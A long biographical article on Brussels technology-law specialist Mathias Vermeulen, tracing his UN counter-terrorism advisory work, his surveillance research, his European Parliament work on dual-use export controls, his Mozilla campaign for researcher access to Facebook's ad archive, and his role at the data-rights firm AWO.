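# Mathias Vermeulen: from privacy law research to public policy director at AWO

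## Who is Mathias Vermeulen, and what does he do at AWO?

Mathias Vermeulen is a Brussels-based specialist in European technology law. He is public policy director of AWO, a law firm and consultancy that works on data protection, artificial intelligence and the regulation of online platforms. He has a doctorate in European privacy law. Before AWO, he worked for a United Nations human-rights expert, a member of the European Parliament and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. In public, he has mainly argued that large online platforms should be legally required to give independent researchers access to their data.

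Most of the information about his career comes from short profiles on the websites of universities, conferences and publishers. The person concerned, or an employer, normally supplies the text of such a profile, so these are largely self-descriptions. The fullest is CPDP's *Mathias Vermeulen*, from Computers, Privacy and Data Protection, a yearly conference in Brussels. It has dates for only two items, his years in the Parliament and his doctorate. LSTS's *Mathias Vermeulen*, from his research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has more on the early posts. Together they give this outline:

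- **Before 2014:** internships in Geneva, with the International Commission of Jurists and with the Special Procedures Unit of the UN's human-rights office.
- **Before 2014:** three or four years as main adviser to Martin Scheinin, the UN Special Rapporteur (an independent expert appointed by the UN) on human rights and counter-terrorism.
- **Undated:** research fellowships at the European University Institute in Florence and at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.
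- **2014 to 2019:** digital policy adviser to Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament.
- **2017:** doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, which he finished while working in the Parliament.
- **Undated, apparently between the Parliament and AWO:** adviser to the Mozilla Foundation.
- **By January 2022:** director of AWO's public policy work.

The profiles differ on how long he held two of these posts. For the UN work, CPDP and LSTS both give three years, while *Mathias Vermeulen*, a profile from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives four. For the Parliament post, CPDP's dates add up to five years, and LSTS and EDPS also give five, but *Mathias Vermeulen*, a profile from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research institute at Columbia University, gives four. In *What's Next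 for the Digital Services Act*, an interview for the website Tech Policy Press, Hendrix (2022) also put it at four years, and Vermeulen did not correct the figure. This difference may mean little, since someone who arrived late in 2014 and left early in 2019 could fairly round either way. The UN figures come without dates, and there is no good reason to prefer one over the other.

### The laws behind the job

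The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is the EU law on the use of information about identifiable people. Companies, public bodies and charities need a legal ground to use this information, and the people it describes can ask to see it or object to its use.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 EU law that sets out the duties of online platforms and search engines. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), it covers online intermediaries from social networks to marketplaces. The strictest duties fall on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. While the law was still a draft, Vermeulen explained to Hendrix how these duties would work. A very large platform must first assess the harms to society that its products and design choices could cause. It then chooses measures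 to reduce them, and an independent auditor checks whether the measures worked. The company has considerable freedom in choosing the measures, and may remove a post, rank it lower, or cut off the money it earns.

The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for makers and users of AI systems according to risk. These laws overlap, since a platform under the DSA must also obey the GDPR when it handles personal data. Vermeulen told Hendrix that it would be "tricky" to see how the two would interact, and much of his later work concerns that overlap.

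AWO calls its field "data rights", meaning the legal rights people have over information about them and the work of enforcing those rights. Enforcement matters most for AWO, because its founders and its first funder believed that the rights existed in law but too few people could afford to use them.

### How AWO began

AWO came out of the Cambridge Analytica affair. In 2018 The Guardian and other newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Afterwards Luminate, a philanthropic funder of digital-rights groups, began talking to the future AWO team about a law firm and consultancy whose core purpose would be to protect people's rights.

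In *Introducing a new data rights agency*, published on the day AWO launched, Luminate argued that the big technology companies had defended their conduct so vigorously that the law had developed piecemeal, through lawsuits, regulation and codes of practice, and to the advantage of whoever had the most money. Luminate paid a consultant to work out a business model, then gave the new firm a start-up grant, whose size it did not state. By the launch, AWO had already spent six months working out of public view and building a client base.

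The statement has no date, but public registers suggest a launch in the first half of 2020. Companies House's *Company Overview for HNK LEGAL LIMITED (12128355)*, an entry in the British company register, has Ben Hayes as a director from 30 July 2019. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* shows that the regulator licensed HNK Litigation Ltd, trading as AWO, on 8 January 2020. (The regulator gives HNK Litigation the company number that belongs to HNK Legal at Companies House. Companies House's *Company Overview for HNK LITIGATION LIMITED (12303177)* has a separate company at the same address, incorporated in November 2019. A change of names or a clerical slip would explain it.)

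AWO is licensed as an alternative business structure (ABS), a form that lets people who are not lawyers own or manage a law firm in England and Wales. AWO needed a structure like this because only one of its three original leaders was there as a practising lawyer. D&AD's *A.W.O*, the British design and advertising body's entry for AWO's launch branding, credits Eric Kind as managing director, Ben Hayes as strategy director and Ravi Naik as legal director.

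Kind had been deputy director of Privacy International for five years and had then run Don't Spy On Us, a coalition for reform of British surveillance law, according to the Open Rights Group's *Eric Kind*. *Meet, Ben Hayes* recounts that Hayes had been a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where he worked on its biometric data policy, and had done similar work for the UN Refugee Agency. Naik was the litigator, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Ravi Naik* lists among his cases claims against Facebook and over Google's data processing, along with the leading case against Cambridge Analytica over political profiling. Vermeulen told Hendrix that he, like Kind, had worked with Privacy International "for quite some time".

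AWO is short for "All Watched Over", from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, which imagines computers and nature living together. The poem appealed because it can be read as a promise or a warning. Tom Sharp, the poet who worked on the branding, told Creative Boom in *The UK's first 'data rights agency' has branding inspired by a poem* that it captured both the good and bad ways people can use data rights. The logo imitates the blacked-out text of a redacted document.

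### Three kinds of work in one firm

Vermeulen told Hendrix that AWO has three "pillars": a law firm in London, a consultancy on GDPR compliance, and a public policy practice, which he directs. Many law firms do the first two, but it is less usual to use all three to support one cause.

Luminate's account of AWO's work puts litigation first. AWO takes claims from individuals, challenges government policies in court, and brings claims over the misuse of many people's data at once. Luminate had previously funded strategic litigation, in which a campaign group looks for the case most likely to change the law. It said AWO would instead take on people who thought they might have a claim and help them find out how far the law protected them. Vermeulen named one client to Hendrix, the American professor David Carroll. AWO represented Carroll in his claim against Cambridge Analytica, with Naik leading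 the case.

In its compliance work, AWO advises organisations on how to handle data properly under the same law, before anyone sues them. Luminate hoped that advising clients with a wide reach would raise standards across whole sectors. It also hoped that fees would eventually cover the model's costs and that other firms would copy it.

Policy work deals with rules that do not exist yet or that regulators have yet to put into practice. Luminate expected original research on surveillance technology, online content, artificial intelligence and the use of data in elections, as well as affordable advice for non-profits and democratic institutions.

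### His post and his titles

Vermeulen says the policy practice advises clients, including civil society organisations and foundations, on European technology policy in general. EDPS lists the subjects of AWO's advice as platform regulation, AI, data protection and data governance. The interview with Hendrix is a typical example of one part of the job, explaining to outsiders where a bill stands, what each institution wants from it and which clauses will matter. Another part is commissioned research. *Nick Botton*, a profile of a senior associate at AWO published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, mentions a 2023 study of digital advertising that AWO carried out for the European Commission. None of these sources covers how many people report to Vermeulen or which projects he leads himself.

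AWO's Brussels operation is small. Companyweb's *Information about Awo Belgium*, which draws on Belgian company filings, shows a company established on 6 April 2020, with the equivalent of three full-time staff and an office on the Square de Meeûs, near the European Parliament. In 2024 its gross margin, roughly its income minus the cost of bought-in goods and services, was about €396,000, and its profit was about €30,000. The gross margin has varied widely, from about €701,000 in 2021 to under €27,000 in 2022.

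Sources give Vermeulen different titles at AWO. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls him "public policy director" in a profile written when AWO was still "new". Tech Policy Press' *Mathias Vermeulen* calls him "a director at AWO in Brussels", and CPDP calls him "co-founder and director". EDPS uses both titles, with "Public Policy Director" under his name and "co-founder and director" in the text below. These titles are compatible. "Director" is probably short for the post he described to Hendrix, and it need not mean that he is a company director in the legal sense. "Public policy director" is the most exact title and therefore preferable.

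It is less clear whether Vermeulen co-founded AWO. The evidence from the firm's start points to three other people. The launch credits name Kind, Hayes and Naik, and the letters HNK in the company names match their surname initials. The Knight First Amendment Institute does not call Vermeulen a founder, and he did not call himself one when Hendrix asked him about AWO. However, CPDP and EDPS both call him a co-founder without qualification, and credits for a branding project are weak evidence of who founded a firm, since designers tend to credit the people they dealt with.

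All this would fit together if he helped to found the Brussels side, which became a company three months after the English firm got its licence. The dates allow it, because his job in the Parliament had ended in 2019. But this is a guess, as is any exact date for his arrival. He was certainly in the post by January 2022, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's description of AWO as new suggests that he was there well before then.

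### Clients and money

Vermeulen told Hendrix in 2022 that AWO's consultancy worked mostly for large foundations, universities and international organisations such as the ICRC, Hayes's former employer. Later descriptions are broader. EDPS refers to "NGOs, companies and governments", and *AWO*, an entry in the Legal 500 law firm directory, adds foundations and individuals. The entry also lists "public affairs advice", which usually includes help with influencing legislation.

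The best list of AWO's named clients is in another legal directory, Chambers, in an *Office Profile* whose text AWO supplied. The campaign groups and trade unions it lists are Big Brother Watch, on facial recognition; Worker Info Exchange, on the gig economy; and UNISON and the Trades Union Congress, on workers' rights. The Serpentine Gallery in London took advice on a generative AI project built on choral data. AWO also advised the UK's data protection regulator about the risks of using machine learning to comply with the Online Safety Act, the British counterpart of the DSA. The only technology company listed is an unnamed "major internet browser provider", which wanted help with ways to measure whether an advert had worked without exposing the people who saw it.

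AWO names only some of its clients, presumably those that agreed to be named or already appear in public court cases. Neither the Chambers profile nor Luminate's statement shows what share of AWO's income comes from companies, governments or foundations.

That gap affects how one should read the firm's policy work, because AWO can have several interests in a single subject. In online advertising, for example, Naik has acted in the leading regulatory complaint against the advertising technology industry, and AWO has advised the unnamed browser company on a more private way of running adverts. According to Botton's profile, AWO also argued in its study for the European Commission that there is a strong case for reforming the digital advertising market. Such a reform could well suit both sets of clients.

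The same goes for the DSA. When the Berlin think tank interface introduced one of Vermeulen's colleagues as a guest at its *Background Discussion* on the new law, it noted that AWO also supports a legal case against Meta over its data protection practices. Meta's Facebook and Instagram are among the platforms with the strictest duties under the DSA.

None of this makes the policy work unsound. A firm that sues platforms learns things about them that a think tank does not, and Luminate paid for this combination of litigation and policy work. But AWO is an adviser and litigant with a declared side, not a neutral research institute, and it would have more work if platforms faced the stronger duties or tougher enforcement that Vermeulen calls for.

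## What did he study and investigate before he entered EU politics?

Before 2014 Vermeulen worked on human rights and security policy. He first advised a UN expert on counter-terrorism law, then researched surveillance technology in Florence and Brussels. Most of his publications from these years are about what governments may do to people, and only a few deal with technology companies.

### Degrees, internships and consultancies

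LSTS lists a joint European master's in human rights and democratisation from the European Inter-University Centre in Italy and the University of Hamburg, and the doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The profiles don't mention a first degree, so it is unclear whether he started out as a lawyer.

Vermeulen did two human rights internships in Geneva. One was at the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers that promotes the rule of law. The other was at the Special Procedures Unit, which supports the UN's special rapporteurs. One of the rapporteurs at the time was Martin Scheinin, a professor of international law who later employed Vermeulen and then co-wrote with him.

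LSTS also says he worked as a consultant for the European Parliament and for Belgium's Standing Intelligence Oversight Committee, which supervises the country's intelligence services. It doesn't say when he did this work or what subjects it covered.

### Working for the UN Special Rapporteur

Scheinin was UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism from 2005 to 2011. The office could not give governments orders, and worked by visiting countries, studying laws and publishing critical reports. *Unilateral Exceptions to International Law*, a 2011 article by Scheinin and Vermeulen, cites several of these reports in its footnotes. In a December 2005 report, Scheinin criticised the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee for often failing to see that governments could use its recommendations to support abuses. Later reports covered the UN's blacklist of suspected Al-Qaida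 and Taliban associates, a 2007 mission to the United States, and the effect of counter-terrorism on privacy.

LSTS and the Knight First Amendment Institute describe Vermeulen as Scheinin's "main advisor", and CPDP describes him as the "lead investigator". The reports carry Scheinin's name, so it is unclear from them which ones Vermeulen worked on. The closest link is to the 2009 privacy report, which contains the same seven-part test for restricting a right as the article Vermeulen co-wrote, as Scheinin and Sorell (2015) point out in *Synthesis report from WP4*. The overlap suggests that the UN work and the academic work influenced each other, but it does not prove that he drafted the report.

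### The case against exceptions for counter-terrorism

The article began as a paper for DETECTER, an EU-funded project that, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, worked out the legal and moral standards that detection technologies must meet in counter-terrorism. The project released the paper in June 2010. Scheinin reprinted the article in his 2013 collection *Terrorism and Human Rights*. According to a footnote, Scheinin was the main author, so the argument is not Vermeulen's alone.

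The article goes through ten arguments that governments have used, or could use, to escape human-rights law when fighting terrorism. Its main point depends on the difference between treaties, which bind the states that join them, and customary law, which consists of practices that states generally accept as binding. Many human rights exist in both forms, so a government that finds a way out of a treaty usually remains bound by the same rule as custom. In most cases, the government escapes only the court or committee that monitors the treaty, according to the paper's summary (DETECTER, 2010). None of the ten arguments affects the most basic norms, such as the ban on torture, from which no state may depart.

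This is a good answer to a government that says it has no obligations, but it is less useful to a detainee, who may have a right but no international court that can hear the case.

Scheinin and Vermeulen first address the "war on terror" argument. Some governments, above all the Bush administration, said they were at war with terrorists, so the laws of war replaced human-rights law. Scheinin and Vermeulen reply that terrorism is normally a crime, and that an attack does not by itself create an armed conflict. There are exceptions, such as Afghanistan in late 2001, when Al-Qaida fought alongside the Taliban government. Even then, human-rights law continues to apply, although the more specific laws of war may affect its interpretation. In a battle, for example, the laws of war help determine which killings are "arbitrary".

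The Bush administration also said that its prisoners were "unlawful combatants", neither soldiers nor civilians, and so had neither group's protection. The article rejects this, arguing that anyone who is no longer a lawful target falls into some protected category and that "unlawful combatant" is a convenient phrase with no legal consequences.

Other governments cited their obligations to the UN. In October 2001 the British delegation told a UN committee that obligations under the UN Charter, including Security Council resolutions on terrorism, would prevail over a human-rights treaty if the two conflicted. Scheinin and Vermeulen answer that there is no such conflict, because the Charter also commits states to human rights and nothing in the main resolution of 2001 required states to violate them. They concede that the blacklist is a harder case, since the Council names individuals and leaves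 governments almost no discretion. They propose that states apply the sanctions but let their own courts review them until the UN offers an effective review.

In two places the article goes further than some courts or treaty texts clearly supported. It argues that the UN and the countries supplying troops can both be responsible for the conduct of international forces, although the European Court of Human Rights had held that only the UN was responsible in Kosovo. It also argues that a state must respect human rights wherever it exercises power, including in a detention centre abroad, but admits that the wording of the main UN treaty gives the opposite view some support.

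The authors accept that a state facing a genuine emergency may formally suspend some rights under international supervision, and even recommend this over informal evasions. For ordinary restrictions, they want a strict test in place of a general "balancing" of rights against security. A restriction must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary in a democratic society. It must not give officials unlimited discretion. It must also be needed for its stated purpose, be the least intrusive measure that would work, and be compatible with other rights.

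The definition of terrorism also matters, because after 2001 governments applied the word to opposition parties, radical trade unions and religious minorities, among others. Scheinin and Vermeulen would define it as deadly or otherwise serious violence against bystanders, or hostage-taking, regardless of the cause it serves.

Vermeulen returned to the subject as sole author of a chapter on renditions (the secret transfer of terrorism suspects between countries) under the Obama administration. The Flemish research portal lists the chapter among his publications and records him as a member of the LSTS research group in Brussels from March 2011 to January 2015.

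### Putting numbers on surveillance

At the European University Institute in Florence, Vermeulen was part of Scheinin's legal team in SURVEILLE, a project that studied whether surveillance technologies were effective, ethical and lawful from 2012 to 2015. He co-wrote two of its reports, Guelke, Sorell and colleagues' *Matrix of Surveillance Technologies* (2013) and van Gulijk, Cayford and colleagues' *Assessment of surveillance technologies and techniques applied in a terrorism prevention scenario* (2014).

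According to Scheinin and Sorell, the project's method turned the legal question into a score, using ideas from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. The lawyers rated the importance of the affected right in the situation as 1, 2 or 4, and rated the depth of the intrusion on the same scale. They multiplied the two ratings, then multiplied the result by 1 if clear precedents existed or by ¾ if they had to rely on their own consensus. A moderate intrusion (2) into a very important right (4), without clear precedents, would score 6.

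A separate team of technology experts gave each measure a usability score of up to 10. A measure that scored 3 or less was judged not to have been proven necessary. The intrusion scale deliberately went higher, to 16, and no security benefit could justify a measure with the maximum score. For other measures, the two scores were a starting point for judging proportionality.

The adjustment for case law is a weakness because it lowers the intrusion score of a technology that courts have not yet considered, making new technologies seem less intrusive when their effects are least certain. The scores also assumed that every measure had a proper legal basis, which someone would still need to check in each country.

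The 2014 report applied the method to a fictional counter-terrorism programme modelled on the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden had revealed. Scheinin and Sorell concluded that such surveillance "fails, and fails drastically". Its usability was medium at best, and it was intrusive enough to be unlawful in Europe. Traditional methods without advanced technology did clearly better. They published this synthesis in April 2015, when Vermeulen was already working in the Parliament, and it does not separate his contribution from the rest of the team's.

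### "Smart" cameras and passenger records

In Brussels he worked on SAPIENT, another EU-funded project, and co-wrote *Smart Surveillance* (2012) with Bellanova and other colleagues. He and Bellanova also published an article from the project, *European 'smart' surveillance*, in the journal *Security and Human Rights* in 2012. They call a system "smart" if it extracts information from raw data, such as video or travel records, and uses it to support automated or partly automated decisions. They use two examples to test supporters' hope that such systems would pick out suspects and leave everyone else alone.

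The first is a pair of European research projects on security cameras, ADABTS and INDECT. Both were developing software to alert an operator to threats or "abnormal behaviour", and both added microphones. INDECT's were for detecting gunshots, screams and breaking glass. ADABTS examined how people moved, sweated, blinked and mumbled, and considered the pitch of their voices.

Vermeulen and Bellanova object less to software that looks for a gun or an abandoned bag than to software that classifies people's behaviour as abnormal. What counts as abnormal depends on the place, the culture and the crime. ADABTS's own documents listed mumbled prayers as a possible sign of terrorism, and leaving a queue to rejoin it at the back as a possible sign of pickpocketing. Vermeulen and Bellanova conclude that so many variables make accurate classification extremely difficult or even impossible. The software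 can also discriminate without anyone intending it, if it repeatedly flags movements that are part of practising a religion.

The teams on both camera projects said they were only doing research and that the eventual users would have to obey the law. So their legal reviews covered their own experiments but not the use of the finished systems, which left the most important legal questions to the police forces and other customers that would buy them.

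The second example is a 2011 European Commission proposal to collect Passenger Name Records, the information airlines gather when people book. Airlines would send a national unit 19 categories of data on every passenger flying into or out of the EU. The unit would use the data to investigate past crimes, check passengers against watch lists, and look for unknown suspects by comparing everyone with a set of risk criteria, which it would improve using the stored records. After 30 days, it would mask the names but keep the data for another five years, and it could unmask the names under certain conditions.

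Vermeulen and Bellanova argued that this system was targeted only in how it processed data. It still collected data on everyone, including the nearly all who were innocent. It also used information that people had given for a commercial purpose for policing, which is hard to reconcile with the data-protection rule that data should be collected for a specific purpose and used only for that purpose.

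They accepted that the proposal had safeguards. It banned the use of data on religion, ethnicity or health, and it required a human to review a match before anyone acted on it. But they warned against assuming that a machine is neutral, or that a human check at the end is enough. They wanted checks on the whole system after it came into use, including statistics on how many people it flagged and what happened to them. Governments might not supply these statistics, since many had failed to provide similar figures under an earlier EU law on storing communications data.

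### Privacy on a public road

Vermeulen and Federico Fabbrini wrote a book chapter comparing how the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court had reviewed GPS surveillance. Each court had a leading case on the subject. Such surveillance raises the question of how much privacy people have on a public street, where they can expect to be seen.

In the European case, *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), German investigators had used GPS to record a suspect's movements for about three months. The Court held that this interfered with his private life, even though he was in public, because the investigators had systematically collected and stored the data. But it regarded GPS as less intrusive than cameras or microphones, which usually disclose more about a person's conduct, opinions and feelings. According to court papers in the database of GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight,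 the strict safeguards for telephone tapping therefore did not apply as such, and the suspect lost the case.

In the American case *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents attached a tracker to the car of a nightclub owner suspected of drug dealing and followed it for 28 days without a valid warrant. The government argued that nobody has a right to privacy on a public road. Open Society Foundations' *U.S. Supreme Court Extends Constitution to GPS Tracking* reported that every judge rejected this argument. They all agreed that the agents had violated the Constitution but disagreed about why. The majority relied on the agents' having physically attached a device to someone's property. Justice Alito, in an opinion quoted by Salem Press, argued more broadly that long surveillance used to be so difficult and expensive that the police rarely attempted it, and that GPS had removed this practical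 protection.

The American majority asked whether a search had taken place, and the answer did not depend on how much the tracker revealed. The European Court asked how serious the interference was and set the required safeguards accordingly. The American approach protected the suspect better in this instance, but the majority's reasoning would not cover tracking through a phone, which doesn't require touching the suspect's property. The European approach covers any systematic recording, but requires weaker safeguards whenever the judges consider the technique mild.

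In a three-page paper, *Secrecy trumps location*, Vermeulen argued that how gravely a detection technology interferes with privacy depends more on whether the authorities use it secretly than on where they use it. On this view, a hidden tracker on a public road could interfere seriously with privacy, even if it yields little more than a list of places. Scheinin and Sorell's later synthesis gave location more weight. It set a presumption against secret surveillance in public places and against both open and secret surveillance in private ones.

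### The doctorate

His 2017 thesis, listed on the Flemish research portal as *Public Privacy*, took up the same problem. According to its subtitle, it examines the right to private life under European law at a time of smartphones, drones and social media. The entry also names Paul De Hert, who had written with Vermeulen before and was probably his supervisor. The portal provides no summary, so the best guide to the thesis is the work that led up to it, including a July 2014 SURVEILLE paper on the scope of private life in public places.

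The main sources of European law on the subject are Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life in Article 7 and personal data separately in Article 8. The distinction between the two rights matters in public places. As Vermeulen and Bellanova explained, the European Court of Human Rights had held that filming a street without recording does not in itself interfere with private life. Judging by such cases, the right to privacy seemed to apply in public only so far as it protected personal data.

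They thought this too narrow, because privacy also protects people's dignity and independence, and without it people are less free to speak, form groups or protest. An authoritarian government could, for example, use smart cameras to spot the first signs of a demonstration. This argument treats privacy as a public good as well as an individual one, so it is harder to dismiss as a private preference that must give way to everyone's security. The thesis may well have extended the argument to phones and drones, but its title alone is not enough to confirm that.

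The words "social media" in the title suggest that his interests were changing. The research portal also lists a chapter in Dutch called *Facebook kijkt mee* ("Facebook is watching too") and an article with De Hert on privacy and public shaming on Twitter. Both concern more than surveillance by the state.

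## What did he do in the European Parliament and at Mozilla?

Between 2014 and 2019 Vermeulen advised Marietje Schaake on digital policy in the European Parliament. He then worked for the Mozilla Foundation, mainly on getting independent researchers access to platform data. His best-documented work there is a 2019 campaign over Facebook's archive of political adverts.

Members of the European Parliament have small personal staffs. A policy adviser typically reads the Commission's proposals, meets the companies, campaigners and officials who want to change them, drafts amendments and speeches, and negotiates wording with other members' advisers. The results go out in the member's name so, as with Scheinin's UN reports, the record shows what Schaake proposed but seldom who wrote it.

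Schaake had represented the Dutch liberal party D66 in the European Parliament since 2009. According to TechTarget's *Marietje Schaake*, she sat on the committees for international trade and foreign affairs, and was her political group's spokesperson on digital trade.

### Copyright, trade and cybersecurity

According to LSTS, Vermeulen worked in the Parliament on copyright reform, the regulation of online content, the EU Cybersecurity Act, the digital chapters of trade agreements, and export controls on dual-use goods.

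The first two are the hardest to document. Knowledge4Innovation's *Marietje Schaake* mentions that she pushed for copyright reform and an open internet, but not which reforms she wanted or what Vermeulen contributed. The only evidence of his work on online content is the entry in his own profile.

Parltrack's *Activities of Marietje SCHAAKE related to 2017/2065(INI)* lists Schaake as the author of the Parliament's report *Towards a digital trade strategy*. The Parliament uses such reports to tell the Commission what it wants from trade negotiations, but they do not make law. Malcolm's *EU Committee on International Trade working document* (2017) quotes an early paper in which she argued that the EU, as the world's biggest exporter of services, should help lead the making of digital trade rules. She also wanted more discussion of how governments draw up such rules.

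In September 2017 the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, set up a task force on software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into a program. Schaake chaired it. *Software Vulnerability Disclosure in Europe* (Pupillo, Ferreira and Varisco, 2018) lists Vermeulen as a member and as her policy adviser. He is not among the four members it names as having drafted chapters.

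One of the two problems the task force dealt with was that researchers who find and report a flaw may face prosecution for hacking, which EU countries define differently. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quoted Schaake warning against "27 or 28 different" legal frameworks. The task force wanted clear legal protection for these researchers and an agreed procedure for reporting flaws. It proposed using the Cybersecurity Act, then a draft, to let the EU's cybersecurity agency write guidelines and run a reporting portal.

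The other problem was governments that discover software flaws and keep them secret, sometimes to use as weapons. The final report recommended that governments normally tell the software's maker immediately, and review any decision to delay at least every six months. The recommendation of immediate disclosure was added late, and CEPS's February 2018 summary, *Software Vulnerability Disclosure in Europe*, did not include it.

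Mozilla also had a seat on the task force, and its policy manager, Jochai Ben-Avie, drafted part of the report. So Vermeulen had probably dealt with Mozilla before he worked there.

### Export controls on surveillance technology

Of Vermeulen's files, export control is the closest to his earlier research on surveillance and the best documented. Under the EU's 2009 system, national authorities inspected and licensed exports of dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses, such as certain chemicals, lasers and software. According to the European Parliament's *Europe should not help dictators spy on their own citizens* (2018), the controls covered goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out a terrorist attack. They were poorly suited to surveillance technology that governments bought to use against their own citizens.

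The Arab Spring exposed this gap. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament agrees stricter rules for dual use technology exports* names Libya, Egypt and Bahrain among the countries that had received European surveillance technology. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added to its control list systems for monitoring internet networks and items related to intrusion software, which secretly breaks into devices. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, traces these additions to revelations about companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team. But a list covers only the products already on it, and surveillance companies release new ones quickly.

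Schaake called for updated controls at a hearing in January 2015, according to EU Reporter's *Human rights and surveillance* (2015). In September 2016 the Commission proposed rewriting the whole regulation, which SIPRI (2018), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes as the main EU instrument for controlling dual-use trade. Klaus Buchner, a German Green, led the Parliament's work on the proposal. Schaake wrote the foreign affairs committee's opinion, and Parltrack's *Activities of Marietje SCHAAKE related to 2016/0295(COD)* lists 111 amendments from her in the trade committee.

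The Commission had treated surveillance technology as another type of dual-use good. Schaake wanted a separate category for items that were specially designed to break into communication systems covertly and that could either directly interfere with rights such as privacy or free speech or do other serious harm.

She also tried to strengthen the "catch-all" control, which lets authorities require a licence for a product that is not on any list. The Commission's version covered serious human-rights violations during armed conflict or internal repression. Schaake dropped the conflict-or-repression condition and applied the control to countries where the UN, the Council of Europe, the EU or national authorities had established serious violations. Under the Commission's text, if one EU country required such a licence, an objection from any other country it consulted would normally cancel the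 requirement. Schaake would have required objections from at least four countries that together had 35% of the EU's population.

Before licensing surveillance technology, authorities would have to consider the risk to privacy, free speech and assembly, as well as the strength of the rule of law in the buyer's country and that country's laws on using the product. An exporter selling to a government would have to tell the authorities exactly which unit would use the product. Each EU country would publish its licensing decisions every month in a searchable form, including refusals and the names of end users.

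These questions resemble the ones in Vermeulen's earlier research projects on surveillance in Europe, and he may well have helped to frame them. But they are standard questions in human-rights law, and Schaake's office could have thought of them without his research.

Some of her amendments would have loosened export controls. She wanted to remove encryption from the control list because the GDPR encouraged companies to encrypt personal data and human-rights defenders relied on encryption for protection. She also wanted to exempt software for authorised security testing, since a broad ban on exporting intrusion tools could affect people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

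In January 2018 the Parliament adopted its position by 571 votes to 29, with 29 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) reproduces the text, whose passage on encryption matches Schaake's amendment almost word for word. The Parliament kept surveillance tools among dual-use goods instead of giving them the separate category she wanted. In the debate she also called for an end to "licence shopping", in which companies look for the EU country most likely to approve an export.

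The Parliament did not vote on a final deal with the member governments until March 2021, after both Schaake and Vermeulen had left. Human Rights Watch (2026) identifies three main changes: a broader definition of surveillance technology with a catch-all control, a duty to consider the destination's human-rights record, and an annual public report on exports. The first two are close to what Schaake had wanted, but the third is much weaker than her monthly register. In the final debate, one of the negotiators conceded that the new law "does not reinvent dual-use export controls" (European Parliament, 2021).

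The licensing rules have not worked well so far. SIPRI found that exporters seemed unsure how to apply the catch-all control. Human Rights Watch concluded in *European Union Surveillance Technology Sold to Rights Violators* (May 2026) that serious flaws in oversight and implementation still allowed sales to abusive users. Schaake helped put human rights into the rules, but national authorities have to enforce them.

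### The move to Mozilla

EDPS calls Vermeulen a "strategic advisor" to the Mozilla Foundation. According to CPDP, he developed initiatives there on researcher access to data and on "open-source auditing" of consumer technology platforms in Europe and the United States. Open-source auditing generally means examining a platform from outside with tools whose code anyone can inspect, such as a browser extension that volunteers install to record the adverts they see. CPDP does not name any tool or audit he worked on.

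In late March 2019, Mozilla published an open letter on political advertising that listed Vermeulen's affiliations as the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the Mozilla Foundation. He had therefore joined Mozilla by then, which fits with his leaving the Parliament early that year.

### What Facebook had promised

The letter concerned a promise under the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation. *The Keys to the Kingdom* (2021), Vermeulen's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how that promise was weakened. In April 2018 the Commission announced a code that would commit platforms to giving academics access to platform data. In the final version, the companies only "acknowledged" the importance of access. They agreed to support good-faith research and not to prohibit or discourage it, but would share datasets only "if relevant and possible". In practice, access amounted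 to archives of political adverts, which Facebook, Google and Twitter each set up.

Vermeulen's essay is the fullest account of the affair in these sources, but he had taken part in the campaign, and Mozilla helped fund the research.

Facebook's archive had a website where anyone could look up individual adverts, but researchers also needed an application programming interface (API), which would let their own software request data in bulk. They were also losing other ways to collect adverts. In January 2019 Facebook changed its code in a way that stopped a browser extension made by Who Targets Me, a British transparency group, from automatically collecting adverts and the reasons users were seeing them. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, a Facebook director said the change was meant to keep people's data from "being misused".

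Mozilla complained to the European Commission. In February, it and 37 civil society organisations published the *Open letter to Facebook*, demanding a working API by 1 April and an end to the harassment of good-faith researchers. Within hours Facebook promised to open the API in late March.

### Five standards and a failed test

Just before the launch, Mozilla published *Facebook and Google* (2019), a letter Vermeulen co-wrote that set out five standards an advertising archive should meet. A month later, Mozilla checked Facebook's tool against those standards in *Facebook’s Ad Archive API is Inadequate*.

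| What the researchers asked for | What Mozilla found in April 2019 |
|---|---|
| All political and issue adverts, without having to search by keyword | Failed: keyword search only, so nobody could tell whether the archive was complete |
| Each advert's content, cost, targeting, audience and engagement | Failed: no data on targeting or engagement |
| Bulk downloads, with a day's data in under two hours | Failed: a study of one region could take months |
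| New adverts within 24 hours, ten years of history and prompt repairs | Too early to judge, though Facebook planned to keep adverts for seven years |
| Free public access and sharing | Too early to judge |

Mozilla's main conclusion was that Facebook had met two of the five standards, although its own analysis had not yet reached a judgement on those two. Mozilla's *Google’s Ad API is Better Than Facebook’s, But* (2019) credited Google with meeting four.

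The open letter is also the best evidence of Vermeulen's own role. He was one of its twelve co-authors, and researchers who wanted to add their names were asked to write to his Mozilla address. He later said that 75 researchers were involved. So he helped write the standards and apparently helped gather support for them. The evidence does not show that he tested the tool himself.

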